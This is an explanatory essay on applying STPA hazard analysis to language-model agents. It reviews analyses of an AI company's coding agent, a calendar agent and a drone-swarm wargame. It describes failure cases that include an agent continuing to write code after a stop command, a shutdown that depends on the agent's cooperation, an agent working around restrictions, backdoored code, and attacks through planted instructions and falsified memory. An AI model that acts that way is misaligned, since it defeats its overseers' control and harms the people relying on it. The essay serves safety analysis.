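# Checking STPA hazard analyses of language-model agents against the failures agents have had

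## How STPA finds hazards and what it leaves to the analyst

A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that pursues a task by calling tools, which may run commands in a shell, send email from an account or change records in a database. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists the other parts of a working deployment: software that assembles prompts and steers the model through a task, a memory, a gateway to the tools, access rules, monitors, logs, and the people who set tasks, review output or can take the system offline. Because the tools act on real accounts and files, an agent's mistake can delete data or spend money before anyone has read what the model wrote.

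System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out in advance how a system could cause harm. It derives hazards from a model of who controls what. Engineers have used it on aircraft, satellites, cars and nuclear plants, and in March 2025 SAE International published a cross-industry standard for it, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries*. The controlled process need not be physical. SAE International mentions STPA's use at Google Maps, where the process is a map made of data. Since 2025 safety researchers have also published STPA analyses of language-model agents. The public record of agent failures has grown over the same period, so it is now possible to compare the hazards in those analyses with failures that have occurred.

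### Accidents without a broken part

Older methods of hazard analysis, such as fault tree analysis, divide a system into components, estimate how often each fails and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their STPA handbook for practitioners, accept that this suits electromechanical equipment. But these methods assume that failures are random and that components behave the same alone as together. Neither assumption holds for software, which does what its code specifies even where the specification is wrong.

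One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as very sensitive sensors on the legs detected a landing. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they vibrated, the sensors signalled a touchdown, and the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors and software worked as specified. Engineers knew unfolding the legs would cause the vibration, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements.

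STPA rests on a model of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. A controller sends commands to a process and uses feedback about their effect to keep it within safe limits, as air traffic control does when it keeps aircraft apart. Losses come from inadequate control, which can result from a broken part, a missing signal, a badly chosen rule or two controllers giving contradictory orders. The model fits agents well because an agent can delete the wrong database while the language model, the shell and the database all run normally.

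Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, report that in every comparison so far it has found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more. Even if they are right, STPA could still miss scenarios, because the comparisons show only that it finds more than methods such as fault tree analysis.

### The four steps

STPA starts with losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as deaths, damaged property, leaked information or a ruined reputation. The analyst then draws a system boundary between what the analysis models and what it treats as environment, and looks for hazards inside that boundary. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but the wind that carries it to a town is not, because no engineer controls the wind. Leveson and Thomas advise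 keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards. Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint. For example, "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation".

The analyst next draws the **control structure**, a diagram of the controllers, the processes they control, the commands they give (called control actions) and the feedback they receive. Command arrows point down and feedback arrows point up. An arrow shows only that a channel exists, not that the recipient obeys.

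Every controller in the diagram has a rule for choosing commands and a process model, which is its internal representation of the thing it controls. In a person this is a mental picture, and in conventional software it is a set of stored values. The lander's software held the value "on the ground" while the spacecraft was in the air. An agent's process model is whatever it treats as true about its files, accounts or databases, and much of that comes from its prompt and tool outputs. Feedback keeps the process model accurate. When feedback is wrong or missing, a controller can follow a good rule and still give a dangerous command.

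**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst now takes each command in the diagram and asks how it could lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities:

- The controller does not give the command.
- The controller gives the command.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or applies it too long.

Leveson and Thomas call these four types "provably complete". The idea is that a controller either gives a command or withholds it, and a command it gives can be wrong for the situation, wrong in its timing or wrong in its length. A command for too much, too little or the wrong direction counts as a variant of giving the command. The last type applies only to commands that have a duration, such as pressing a brake.

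For each unsafe control action, the analyst has to state the context that makes it unsafe, since nobody would build in a command that was dangerous in every context. The analyst lists the action even if a safeguard against it already exists, because STPA is a worst-case method and in the worst case the safeguard does not work.

**Loss scenarios.** The last step asks why an unsafe control action would occur, or why a safe one would fail to take effect. The handbook sorts the answers into those two groups. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, divides them further by going round the control loop, which gives four classes. He illustrates them with the lander, where the unsafe control action is "disable the thrusters while the spacecraft is in the air":

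- *Wrong decision despite correct feedback.* The sensors correctly show that the lander is in the air, and the controller disables the thrusters anyway.
- *Bad feedback.* The sensors signal a touchdown while the lander is in the air. This is what happened on Mars.
- *A command that the control path does not carry out properly.* The controller sends no disable command, yet the lander receives one, perhaps from another controller. The opposite case also belongs here: the controller sends a necessary command and it never arrives.
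- *A process that does not respond as expected.* No disable command reaches the thrusters and they shut down all the same.

Combining each of these four classes with each of the four types of unsafe control action gives sixteen sentence templates. The analyst fills in the controller, the command and the context.

### An invented example: the refund agent

Suppose an online shop lets an agent answer its customers' messages and pay refunds. The owner names two losses: the shop loses money (L-1), and customers lose money the shop owes them (L-2). The analyst draws the system boundary around the agent, the payment system, the order records and a support manager, and leaves customers and banks outside. The resulting hazards are that the shop pays out money it does not owe (H-1) and that it keeps money it owes (H-2).

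At the top of the control structure the manager sets the refund rules and can suspend the agent. The agent sends the command "issue refund" to the payment system, which returns a confirmation. The order records show the agent what the customer paid and whether the goods have come back. Testing the one command in all four ways gives this:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not issue a refund when the goods have come back and the rules entitle the customer to one | H-2 |
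| Given | The agent issues a refund when the customer has already had one for the same order | H-1 |
| Given, wrong amount | The agent issues a refund larger than the price when the customer returns an item | H-1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent issues a refund before the warehouse has checked the returned goods | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable to a single payment. If the shop refunds in monthly instalments, the agent continues them after the customer has the full price back | H-1 |

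Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to recheck every type they have marked as not applicable. The last row shows why, since whether the type in that row applies depends on how the shop pays.

In the double refund example, a customer returns a pair of shoes, and the agent correctly issues a refund. The payment system pays, but the connection times out before the confirmation reaches the agent. The order records update only overnight, so they show no refund either. An hour later the customer writes to ask where the money is. In the agent's process model, no refund has gone out, so the agent issues a second one. The shop has paid money it did not owe (H-1) and has lost money as a result (L-1).

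This is a bad-feedback scenario, and it suggests two repairs. The payment system should update the order records at once, and it should reject a second full refund on the same order number. If the records had shown the first refund and the agent had paid again because the customer insisted, updating the records faster would not have helped, but the check on the order number would still have worked. Engineers therefore need the scenario as well as the unsafe control action, because the same wrong command can have causes that call for different repairs.

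### What the procedure fixes and what the analyst chooses

Once "issue refund" is in the control structure, the rest follows a set pattern. The analyst has to consider all four types and then look for scenarios in all four classes, and a reviewer can spot an empty cell. Thomas lists this among the advantages of his scheme. He also says the scheme makes the result depend less on who does the analysis and could support mathematical proofs of scenario coverage. He reports that in every case during eight years of trials, it found scenarios that people had previously overlooked. That is good evidence for the newer procedure, and it also means the earlier work in those cases had unnoticed gaps.

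Even the systematic part of STPA needs imagination, because the method supplies the four types of unsafe control action but leaves the analyst to think of the contexts. A cell in the table may hold no unsafe control action, or one, or several, and there is no rule for telling when the analyst has thought of them all. "When the customer has already had one" is in the table because somebody thought of duplicate refunds. The scenarios also depend on what people can supply. Thomas notes that the person running the STPA may not know the answer to "why?" and may have to get it from experts on the system.

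The analyst's larger choices, which losses to consider and which commands to include in the control structure, come before the four questions. Suppose that the shop's agent can also look up orders, and that it tells anyone who quotes an order number where the buyer lives. The analysis above would miss this leak, however long the analyst spent asking the four questions about "issue refund". The owner did not name loss of privacy, so no hazard concerns disclosure, and the control structure has no command for giving out order details.

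Leveson and Thomas say openly that stakeholders choose the losses and that the system is "an abstraction conceived by the analyst". They recommend a boundary that includes the parts over which the designers have some control. A loss can still fall on people outside that boundary, but a controller outside it gets no row in the table. The method allows for correction, starting from something the analyst has already noticed. An analyst who finds an unsafe control action that matches no hazard should consider adding a hazard, and one who has mislabelled a command as feedback will usually meet the same problem again among the scenarios.

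In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to an AI company's internal coding agent. They say that choosing losses, boundaries and controllers is a matter of interpretation, and that different analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, whose purpose is to make such judgements open to audit. That seems fair but limited. An outsider can dispute a boundary more easily when it is written down, but still has to know from a source other than the analysis what it should have included.

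### Why a safety case needs a completeness claim

Hazard lists matter most when somebody relies on them to decide whether to put a system into use. Many industries make that decision using a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Car makers and health services have since adopted them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to them in their safety frameworks.

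*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a common practice in which engineers list the hazards first and then often divide the argument by hazard, showing that the measures against each one are sufficient. For the shop, the argument would be that the agent is safe because the shop has H-1 and H-2 under control. Even if the shop proves both, the conclusion follows only if no other hazard matters, which is the completeness claim. If a hazard is missing from the list, the finished document contains no argument or evidence about it, and nothing in the document looks wrong.

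Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the difficulty. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* identifies three threat models in the safety case, covering sabotage of code, research and decisions, but finds no argument that the list is complete. It also disputes the premise that a misaligned AI would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to do severe harm. One of its counterexamples is the trading firm Knight Capital, where a faulty software release in August 2012 sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The episode involved no AI, so it cannot show that Gemini could do the same, but it does show that large losses can happen without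 anyone hiding anything.

An STPA can support a limited version of the completeness claim: for these losses, this boundary and these commands, the analyst has considered every type of unsafe control action. A safety case for an agent in use needs the stronger claim that the list contains the hazards that matter in that use. Whether it does depends on the losses, boundary, controllers and commands that the analyst chose at the start. The analyst cannot check those choices with the four questions, but can check them against failures that real agents have had.

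## The analysis of an AI company's internal coding agent

Comparing an STPA with real failures requires a published analysis that lists its hazards, commands and unsafe control actions in full. Carlucci and colleagues' June 2026 analysis of a coding agent that an AI company uses on its own software appears to be the fullest one published for an agent deployment. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, had already analysed a similar agent to demonstrate the method, but printed only four of 18 hazards and followed only one loss, the loss of intellectual property. That paper's example unsafe control actions cover four commands and are numbered up to 24.

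Carlucci and colleagues put most of their STPA in an appendix, which lists the losses, the hazards, 22 unsafe control actions and 35 types of cause. The main text shows one unsafe control action and two of its possible causes, and also covers two companion methods, STECA and FRAM.

### The company and its losses

The company in the analysis is generic, based on what AI developers publish about themselves, mainly safety frameworks, risk reports and accounts of how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their agents. Its engineers give the agent coding tasks, some of which run for hours or a whole day. The agent writes code, runs shell commands and can reach some sensitive internal systems. Other AI models monitor its sessions and pass a small share of them to people. Staff review its code before it enters a shared codebase, and someone usually has to approve any command not on a list of permitted ones.

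The system boundary runs around the developer's organisation. The stakeholders are the developer and its executives, and on their behalf the authors define six losses:

- L-1: intellectual property or proprietary information
- L-2: integrity regarding the company's ethical standards or safety policies
- L-3: reputation
- L-4: revenue or shareholder value
- L-5: regulatory compliance or legal standing
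- L-6: human agency or control over internal infrastructure or the codebase

The analysis concentrates on L-1 and L-6. All six losses fall on the company and none on customers, bystanders or the public, even though the paper's definition of losing control includes serious harm to society. If the agent damaged another firm's server, the analysis could count the lawsuit under L-5 and the bad press under L-3, but not the damage to the server or the harm to its owner.

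### Eight hazards

| Hazard | In plain words | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| H-1 | The agent has more technical permissions than its task requires | L-1, L-2, L-3, L-5, L-6 |
| H-2 | The company integrates the agent's output without effective independent checking | L-1, L-2, L-3, L-5, L-6 |
| H-3 | Critical monitoring data reaches people only after automated tools alone have filtered it | L-1, L-2, L-3, L-5, L-6 |
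| H-4 | The safeguards do not match what the model can do or how independently it works | All six |
| H-5 | The agent has a task that goes beyond what the company has validated it for | L-1, L-2, L-3, L-5 |
| H-6 | The agent works faster than the company can detect a problem and step in | L-1, L-3, L-4, L-5, L-6 |
| H-7 | The system under evaluation has influenced the safety criteria, monitoring tools or training data | L-2, L-3, L-5, L-6 |
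| H-8 | Dependencies in the deployment prevent a safe rollback or shutdown | L-3, L-4, L-6 |

Most of these eight hazards are conditions of weak oversight. In the invented refund shop, the hazards were states close to the loss, such as the shop paying out money it did not owe. Mylius also has a hazard of that kind, in which the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. None of the eight is a state in which the agent has deleted data or confidential files have left the company. Such damage can still fall under one of them, because an agent that deletes a production database probably had more permissions than it needed (H-1). But by the same reasoning, almost any serious mistake by an agent would fall under H-1 or H-4, so the fact that a failure fits one of these hazards is weak evidence that the analysts foresaw it.

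The safety constraints are more specific. Carlucci and colleagues write three for each hazard, 24 in all. The first covers how to avoid the hazardous state, the second how to get out of it, and the third how to recover if losses have already occurred. For H-1, the company must give the agent only the permissions its current task needs. If the agent has more, the system must detect and revoke the excess before the agent uses it. If the agent has already used the excess and caused losses, the company must undo the changes, which includes revoking credentials the agent obtained, removing accounts it created and restoring configurations. Under the recovery constraint for H-8, if an ordinary shutdown fails, the company should stop the agent from outside by terminating the infrastructure it runs on, cutting its network connection or revoking its credentials.

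### Three controllers and seven commands

The control structure has three controllers: the company's safety and security oversight function, a software engineer and the agent. The codebase, at the bottom, is the controlled process. The agent takes commands from the engineer and the oversight function and gives commands to the codebase.

The table below lists the seven commands and how many unsafe control actions the analysis found for each. "Timing" means too early, too late or out of order, and "duration" means stopped too soon or applied too long. Killing an instance means shutting down one running copy of the model.

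| Command | Given by | Unsafe control actions | Types with no entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA-1: kill instance | Engineer | 4 | Duration |
| CA-2: chat commands | Engineer | 4 | Duration |
| CA-3: change permissions | Engineer | 3 | Duration |
| CA-4: kill instance | Oversight | 3 | Duration |
| CA-5: replace the agent's output with a trusted model's | Oversight | 2 | Timing, duration |
| CA-6: write code | Agent | 4 | Duration |
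| CA-7: execute shell commands | Agent | 2 | Timing, duration |

Code review is missing from this structure. H-2 is the hazard of integrating code without effective checking, and the paper's glossary gives the approval of a proposed code change as an example of a control action, but the table includes neither a reviewer nor an approval. The authors also applied STECA to the same kind of public material, and there they list fifteen controllers, including a code reviewer and a person who approves the agent's commands. The STPA never applies its four questions to a reviewer who approves a bad change or approves a change before the tests have finished. It does mention careless checking later, as a possible cause of mistakes by other people and the agent.

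The authors also describe the engineer as a controlled process, which means that somebody directs the engineer's work. But the table lists no commands to the engineer, so the authors don't analyze instructions from the oversight function to engineers, such as an order to stop using the agent for a week.

### The unsafe control actions

Seven commands and four types give 28 cells. The authors fill 19 of them, and three of those cells hold two entries each, which makes 22 unsafe control actions. Sixteen concern the engineer or the oversight function, and only six concern the agent. Five entries matter most for comparison with real failures:

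| Label | Unsafe control action | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-1.1 | The engineer does not kill the instance when the model no longer responds in the chat | H-1, H-2, H-4, H-8 |
| UCA-3.1 | The engineer does not change permissions when the model has more than the task requires | H-1, H-2, H-3, H-4, H-8 |
| UCA-6.2 | The agent produces code with a security hole, a backdoor or something else harmful in it | H-1, H-2, H-4, H-5, H-7 |
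| UCA-6.3b | The agent writes code after a cancellation of the task or a stop command from the engineer | H-2, H-6, H-8 |
| UCA-7.1 | The agent executes shell commands that exceed the scope of its task | H-1, H-2, H-4, H-6, H-8 |

Some of these entries are much more specific than others. UCA-6.3b names a situation that an engineer could write a test for. UCA-7.1 covers any command outside the task, from installing an unneeded package to wiping a disk. STPA requires a context for every entry, and "outside the scope of the task" is a vague one, because disagreements about a task's scope often arise only after something has gone wrong.

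The only other entry for shell commands, UCA-7.2, covers an agent that does not run a command the task needs. The timing cell is empty. Suppose an engineer asks the agent to change a database's layout after the nightly backup finishes, and the agent starts too early. The command is within the scope of the task and unsafe only because of its timing, so neither entry clearly covers it. The table includes an agent that keeps writing code after a stop command (UCA-6.3b), but not one that keeps running shell commands after a stop command. On a generous reading, UCA-7.1 could cover that case, because a cancelled task has no scope left.

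The whole duration column is also empty. This is partly legitimate, because duration applies only to commands that last for some time. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* adds that where separate commands start and stop an activity, stopping too soon counts as giving the stop command too early, which belongs in the timing column. Killing an instance is a single act, so leaving its duration cell empty omits nothing. A late change of permissions has its own entry in the timing column.

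That defence does not work for the two commands that also lack a timing entry. The oversight function could replace the agent's output with a trusted model's and then switch back too soon, and a shell command can start a process that keeps running after it should have ended. Either problem could go in either column, but the table has it in neither. Mylius filled the duration cell for three of the four commands in print. In one of those entries, the company keeps a deployment shut down for too long after an investigation, and in another, the agent keeps access to data for longer than its task requires. Similar entries would have been possible here.

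Some of the links between entries and hazards are loose. Nine of the 22 entries link only to H-4 and H-5. Seven of these are needless or premature interventions, such as killing a model that is working normally, and in the other two the agent does not do work it should. It is hard to see how killing a healthy model would leave the safeguards mismatched to its capabilities (H-4) or give it a task beyond its validated range (H-5). A more obvious result is interrupted work or a half-finished change to the codebase, but the analysis has no hazard for either. Under the handbook's rule, an unsafe control action that fits no hazard is a reason to consider adding a hazard.

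### From about 250 scenarios to 35 archetypes

The last step of the analysis follows the four classes of scenario set out by Thomas. A language model drafted scenarios in all four classes for each of the 22 unsafe control actions, producing about 250, or nearly three for each combination of action and class. The paper describes these as "independently verified" but does not explain how. Most were too specific to be useful for such a simple control structure, so a separate instance of the language model sorted them into general types, which the paper calls generalised loss scenario archetypes. The text gives their number as approximately 30, but the table lists 35: ten in which a controller decides wrongly despite correct feedback, nine in which the feedback is bad, seven in which the control path does not carry out a command properly, and nine in which the controlled process does not respond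 as expected.

The main text illustrates the step with UCA-4.3a, in which the oversight function kills the agent only after it has produced harmful output. The staff may have seen the danger but had to wait for a decision procedure to finish (archetype 3), or a warning may have reached them late (archetype 11). A quicker approval procedure would fix only the first problem. The second is plausible on the public record, since Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that takes place after a session has ended, and OpenAI reports a delay of about 30 minutes before human review. Oddly, neither the main text nor the table links UCA-4.3a to H-6, the hazard of an agent that works faster than its overseers can intervene.

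Six archetypes are close to things that agents have done or that their operators have run into:

- **Archetype 9, scope misinterpretation.** The controller understands the task more broadly or more narrowly than the person who set it intended. An agent told to tidy a folder might treat everything in it as disposable. This is one of the causes given for UCA-7.1 and UCA-6.3b.
- **Archetype 10, completion or eagerness bias.** Training has left the controller with a tendency to finish, or to start quickly, that outweighs a stop signal or the need to wait for complete information. It is also a cause of UCA-6.3b.
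- **Archetype 13, feedback from the wrong source or context.** The controller relies on information that was accurate where it came from and does not apply here. An agent might follow instructions written for a test system while working on the live one. The authors link it to UCA-7.1 among others.
- **Archetype 21, a policy change that does not take effect.** Somebody reduces the agent's permissions in the official settings, but a credential issued before the change still works. This belongs with UCA-3.1 and the other permission entries.
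- **Archetype 23, shutdown that depends on cooperation.** The kill command works only if the agent takes part in its own termination, so an unresponsive agent can put it off indefinitely. It is a cause of UCA-1.1, and stopping the agent from outside, as the recovery constraint for H-8 requires, would deal with it.
- **Archetype 33, working around a constraint.** A restriction blocks the controlled process, which then finds another route to its goal, and that route may weaken a safety control.

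Archetype 33 describes an agent going beyond what its operators allowed. The table links it to UCA-3.2, where the engineer changes permissions that were already appropriate, and to UCA-7.2, where the agent does not run a command that the task needs. In both places the workaround follows from an obstacle to legitimate work, which is a reasonable account of how workarounds start. It is surprising, though, that the table does not link the archetype to UCA-7.1, where the agent runs an unauthorised command. A reader who looked there would find only misread scope and misapplied information as causes.

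The analysis explains the agent's own commands less fully than the commands meant to restrain it. The table links each of the 22 unsafe control actions to at least one archetype, with 93 links in total. Only 16 of these are for the agent's six unsafe control actions, while 11 are for a single oversight failure, not killing an agent that is producing harmful output (UCA-4.1). Harmful code (UCA-6.2) is linked only to the archetype of a controller that has become over-confident and no longer scrutinises outputs. That could explain why nobody caught a backdoor, but it does little to explain why a model would write one.

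Some of the missing explanations are already in the list under other commands. Archetype 12 covers false or fabricated feedback and would fit a document planted to mislead an agent, but the analysis links it only to commands from the engineer and the oversight function. Archetype 22 covers a correct command that goes to the wrong target. It could describe an agent that runs a deletion on the wrong machine, but the analysis uses it only for a person or team killing the wrong instance. None of the seven archetypes about badly executed commands is linked to a command from the agent. The language model drafted scenarios in all four classes for every entry, so the original 250 presumably included some in which the agent's commands were badly executed. Either these were lost when the scenarios were grouped, or the column of links is incomplete.

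### Limits the authors state

Carlucci and colleagues worked only from public sources. They had worried that these would be too sparse, but found enough to draw a plausible control structure. They say that their STPA covers only some of the unsafe control actions a full application would produce, and that completing it would take more detailed knowledge of a company's real controls. They kept the scenarios abstract partly so that the published analysis would not serve as an operational blueprint.

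They also warn that help from a language model can skew which scenarios get considered and does not guarantee full coverage, so the archetypes are best read as candidates rather than a complete list. They do not rank the findings by likelihood or severity, because that would require incident histories, monitoring volumes and figures on reviewer capacity, which only developers have. They think numbers derived from the public record would look more precise than they are. Lacking the developers' data, they also have not confirmed that any of the hazards occurs in practice, and they ask developers to check each finding against their actual systems.

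The public sources used for the analysis already described agents getting round restrictions and acting against explicit warnings, and the authors included such behaviour in their description of the company. Archetype 33 therefore generalises from something developers had already reported. A later workaround by another agent would be weaker evidence that the analysis can predict failures than the publication dates alone suggest.

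## Analyses of other language-model systems

Researchers have published STPA work on at least six other systems that contain language models. Most of this work demonstrates a method, so it includes only a few examples, whereas Carlucci and colleagues print a full table. The systems analysed range from an agent with three tools to a whole company.

### A calendar agent with three tools

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, January 2026) describes a deliberately small system, a calendar agent that resolves clashes whenever somebody edits the calendar. The agent can list all events with their details, change an event and send an email. Doshi, Hong and colleagues prefer narrow agents because they think it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that can do almost anything.

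In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same hour as a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and discloses details of the appointment. Nobody attacks the agent, and all three tools work normally. The paper also cites a demonstration by security researchers in which planted instructions led an agent to publish data from a private GitHub repository.

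The analysis starts with the people the agent affects. The user is a direct stakeholder, and the other people at the meeting are indirect ones. The analysis lists what each group values and inverts each value into a loss. It then identifies the agent behaviour that could cause each loss, selects the losses important enough to address, and sets requirements. The last step turns each requirement into a specification that software can check.

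| | Privacy | Timely news of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Who values it | The user | The other attendees |
| Loss | Private information leaks | Attendees hear of a change late |
| Requirement | Emails give only the essential details of the event, and no private information unless the user authorises it | After changing an event, the agent promptly tells all other attendees |
| Specification | Event details are private to the people attending, information derived from them is at least as private, and no email contains data private from its recipient | The agent sends one email to every attendee directly after each change |

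The requirements are ordinary prose, which a language model may or may not follow. The specifications restrict where data can go and in what order the agent can call its tools, so a separate program can enforce them by intercepting each call. Depending on the call, the program would block it, require it, allow it or ask the user. The program would need information on which data is private, so Doshi and colleagues propose an extension to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. The extension would require tools to carry labels for what they can do, how sensitive their data is and how far to trust their output.

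The authors tested the rules in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Its analyser searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set limit. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an external email. With the rules and the required confirmations, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and email the participants. The rules therefore stop the leak in the Alloy model, up to that limit. The authors have not yet built the program that would enforce them on a working agent. The result also depends on correct labels. If a tool labelled the title of the medical appointment as public, the rules would not keep it out of an external email.

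The paper has no control structure and no table of unsafe control actions, so the two middle steps of STPA are missing. The authors also say the agent could move an important meeting, or overwrite or delete a critical event, but neither requirement prevents this. An agent that moved a board meeting to a Sunday and emailed every member about it would satisfy both specifications. Asking the four questions about "change event" would probably have exposed the gap, because the second question is whether giving the command can cause harm.

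The questions might also have exposed a conflict between the rules. One of the paper's suggested cautious policies forbids the agent to send email after it has listed events. But the agent has to list events to find a clash, and the second specification then requires it to email the attendees. Taken literally, the policy would make the agent break that specification every time it moved a meeting. A table with a row for "does not send the email" would have made the conflict easier to notice.

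Doshi and colleagues use the calendar as a motivating example and don't claim that two requirements are enough, so their paper is little evidence of how many hazards a full STPA of the agent would find. It usefully includes people who neither own nor use the agent, whom the two analyses of coding agents leave out.

### Which parts count as controllers

In a June 2025 analysis, Mylius treated the AI company as the system. The analysis lists 13 entities inside the system boundary, including the agent, the developer who uses it, several monitoring models, a human auditor and an automated check on file access. The fourteenth entity, the internet, is outside the boundary, although the agent can search for web pages and interact with them through a browser. The analysis covers only the period after deployment.

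All six losses fall on the company. They are lost intellectual property, lost research productivity, reputational damage, financial loss, legal violations and lost operational capacity. Mylius notes that a full STPA might consider losses to other stakeholders, such as compromised national security. Lost research productivity covers interrupted or unfinished work, which Carlucci and colleagues left without a hazard.

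The analysis pursues only one of its 18 hazards, sensitive data reaching outsiders. All 18 come from a threat model that Mylius assumes somebody has already developed. The four questions could still reveal new ways for the company to reach one of those 18 states. But the states were chosen before the STPA, so a good match between the hazard list and a later failure would be partly due to the threat model.

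*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, December 2025) draws the system differently. Fillingham worked on both this paper and the later analysis of the coding agent, so the two are not fully independent. The earlier paper provides a table of prompts for the last step of an STPA, when the analyst asks why an unsafe control action would occur. Each of its roughly two dozen rows links a cause to a characteristic of AI. For example, an organisation may depend on an AI so heavily that nobody is willing to restrict it. The hazard column contains a placeholder, "System safety constraint X not met", for the analyst to replace.

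The table covers a single control pattern, in which people control a process that contains an AI, and the AI is never a controller. In the invented refund shop, the analyst would ask whether the manager suspended the agent in time. The analyst would treat the second refund as behaviour of the controlled process and would never ask the four questions about the command "issue refund". The causes in the table are therefore mostly reasons why human control fails. Many later failures of agents could fit the row for an AI that pursues goals different from those intended, but an analyst couldn't tell from that row which command the agent would get wrong.

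Barrett and colleagues state that their analysis covers only the operating phase and excludes management and regulation, interactions between agents, automated AI controllers, and malicious people inside or outside the system. An attack through planted text is therefore outside its scope. They call the table preliminary and say that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis technique can guarantee that it finds every hazard, a limit that applies directly to the completeness claim in a safety case.

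Their worked example is an invented intelligence agency whose agent reads chat messages and flags planned bombings. The analysis has one loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and one hazard, an unidentified bombing threat. It has four unsafe control actions, one of each type, all by the human controllers. In one, they take an inadequate agent out of operation too late. In another, they put the agent back into use, wrongly believing it is safe.

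The example also shows that a loss can first appear late in an analysis. One row in the detailed table mentions "people impacted by false alarms", but the list of losses at the start includes none for them, and none is added later. The list also has no loss for the people whose private messages the agent reads.

### A wargame with two teams

The Software Engineering Institute, a US government-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on STPA for language-model systems since at least January 2024, when Schulker (2024) presented *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*. It analyses a system that answers questions about military planning orders, which can run to more than 100 pages each. The example loss is a planning decision based on faulty information, and the matching hazard is a wrong answer from the system.

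Schulker lists 17 unsafe control actions, including a search component returning irrelevant records and a person not checking the output. Most lack the context that would make the action unsafe. For example, "LLM provides response too late" leaves open what the response is too late for. The system only supplies information, so a wrong answer does harm when somebody acts on it. The list is therefore a poor guide to agents that delete files or send money. Schulker used it mainly to see which published measures of language models were relevant to the losses, and found that these measures did not help with cyber and information security.

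In March 2026 the institute reported a more demanding exercise, in which two teams worked on a swarm of drones that guards the perimeter of a base (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026, *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*). One human operator tells an agent what the swarm should do. The agent sends mission commands through a tool server, a flight control system steers the drones, and a vision model reports what their sensors detect. The four losses are death or injury, lost equipment, failure to defend the base and the loss of sensitive information.

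The defending team, Blue, used STPA-Sec, a version of STPA whose scenarios include deliberate attacks. Blue drew the control structure, anticipated attacks and chose defences. The attacking team, Red, used a modified form of the same method with incomplete knowledge of the system. Red first identified five responsibilities that any such system would have, such as planning a mission, avoiding obstacles and recognising things worth reporting. All five existed in Blue's design.

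Both teams identified the same four losses, in a different order. They also found most of the same hazards, but Red listed one that Blue had missed, a drone that becomes uncontrollable. Walsh and colleagues find the overlap unsurprising because hazards do not depend on how engineers build the system. An earlier study from the same institute, Walsh and Schulker's *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (2025), supports this explanation. It reduced 100 incidents from a public database to seven losses and 14 hazards, none of them specific to AI. Walsh and Schulker suggest that the unsafe control actions and scenarios may be specific to AI. If so, agreement on hazards is fairly easy to reach, and a better test of an analysis is whether it identifies the right unsafe control actions and scenarios.

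Blue did worse on that test. Red devised 21 attacks, 20 of which were relevant to the system. Blue had not anticipated 11 of the 21, and 10 attacks at least partly succeeded. Walsh and colleagues don't report how many of those ten Blue had failed to anticipate, so the figures don't show how much the gaps in Blue's analysis helped the attacks succeed.

Three of the attacks aim at the same unsafe control action: a drone does not issue an alert when an unidentified person is present.

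- Intruders disguise themselves as friendly troops. Blue had a system of visual tags for recognising its own side, so this fails.
- Intruders wear patterns designed to confuse the vision model. Blue had considered countermeasures, but the teams could not settle the outcome without practical tests.
- Decoys attract the drone's attention elsewhere. The drone is designed to investigate ambiguous signs, so it leaves its planned route, and Blue had no defence.

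In the third attack, every component does what its designers intended, which is the kind of accident STPA is meant to find. To stop it, Blue needed to know that a missing alert is dangerous and also needed a scenario in which the drone's rule for investigating suspicious signs took it away from the intruders.

The exercise is still limited evidence about agents. It covers one system, and the need for practical tests suggests that the teams judged at least some outcomes by argument. Only two of the 21 attacks clearly target the language model, one through instructions planted in the physical surroundings and the other by filling its memory with false alarms. Both teams also used versions of the same method, so both could have missed hazards that the method tends to miss, and the count of 11 probably understates what Blue overlooked. Even so, the second team found gaps that Blue had missed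 in its own analysis.

### STPA applied to an STPA tool

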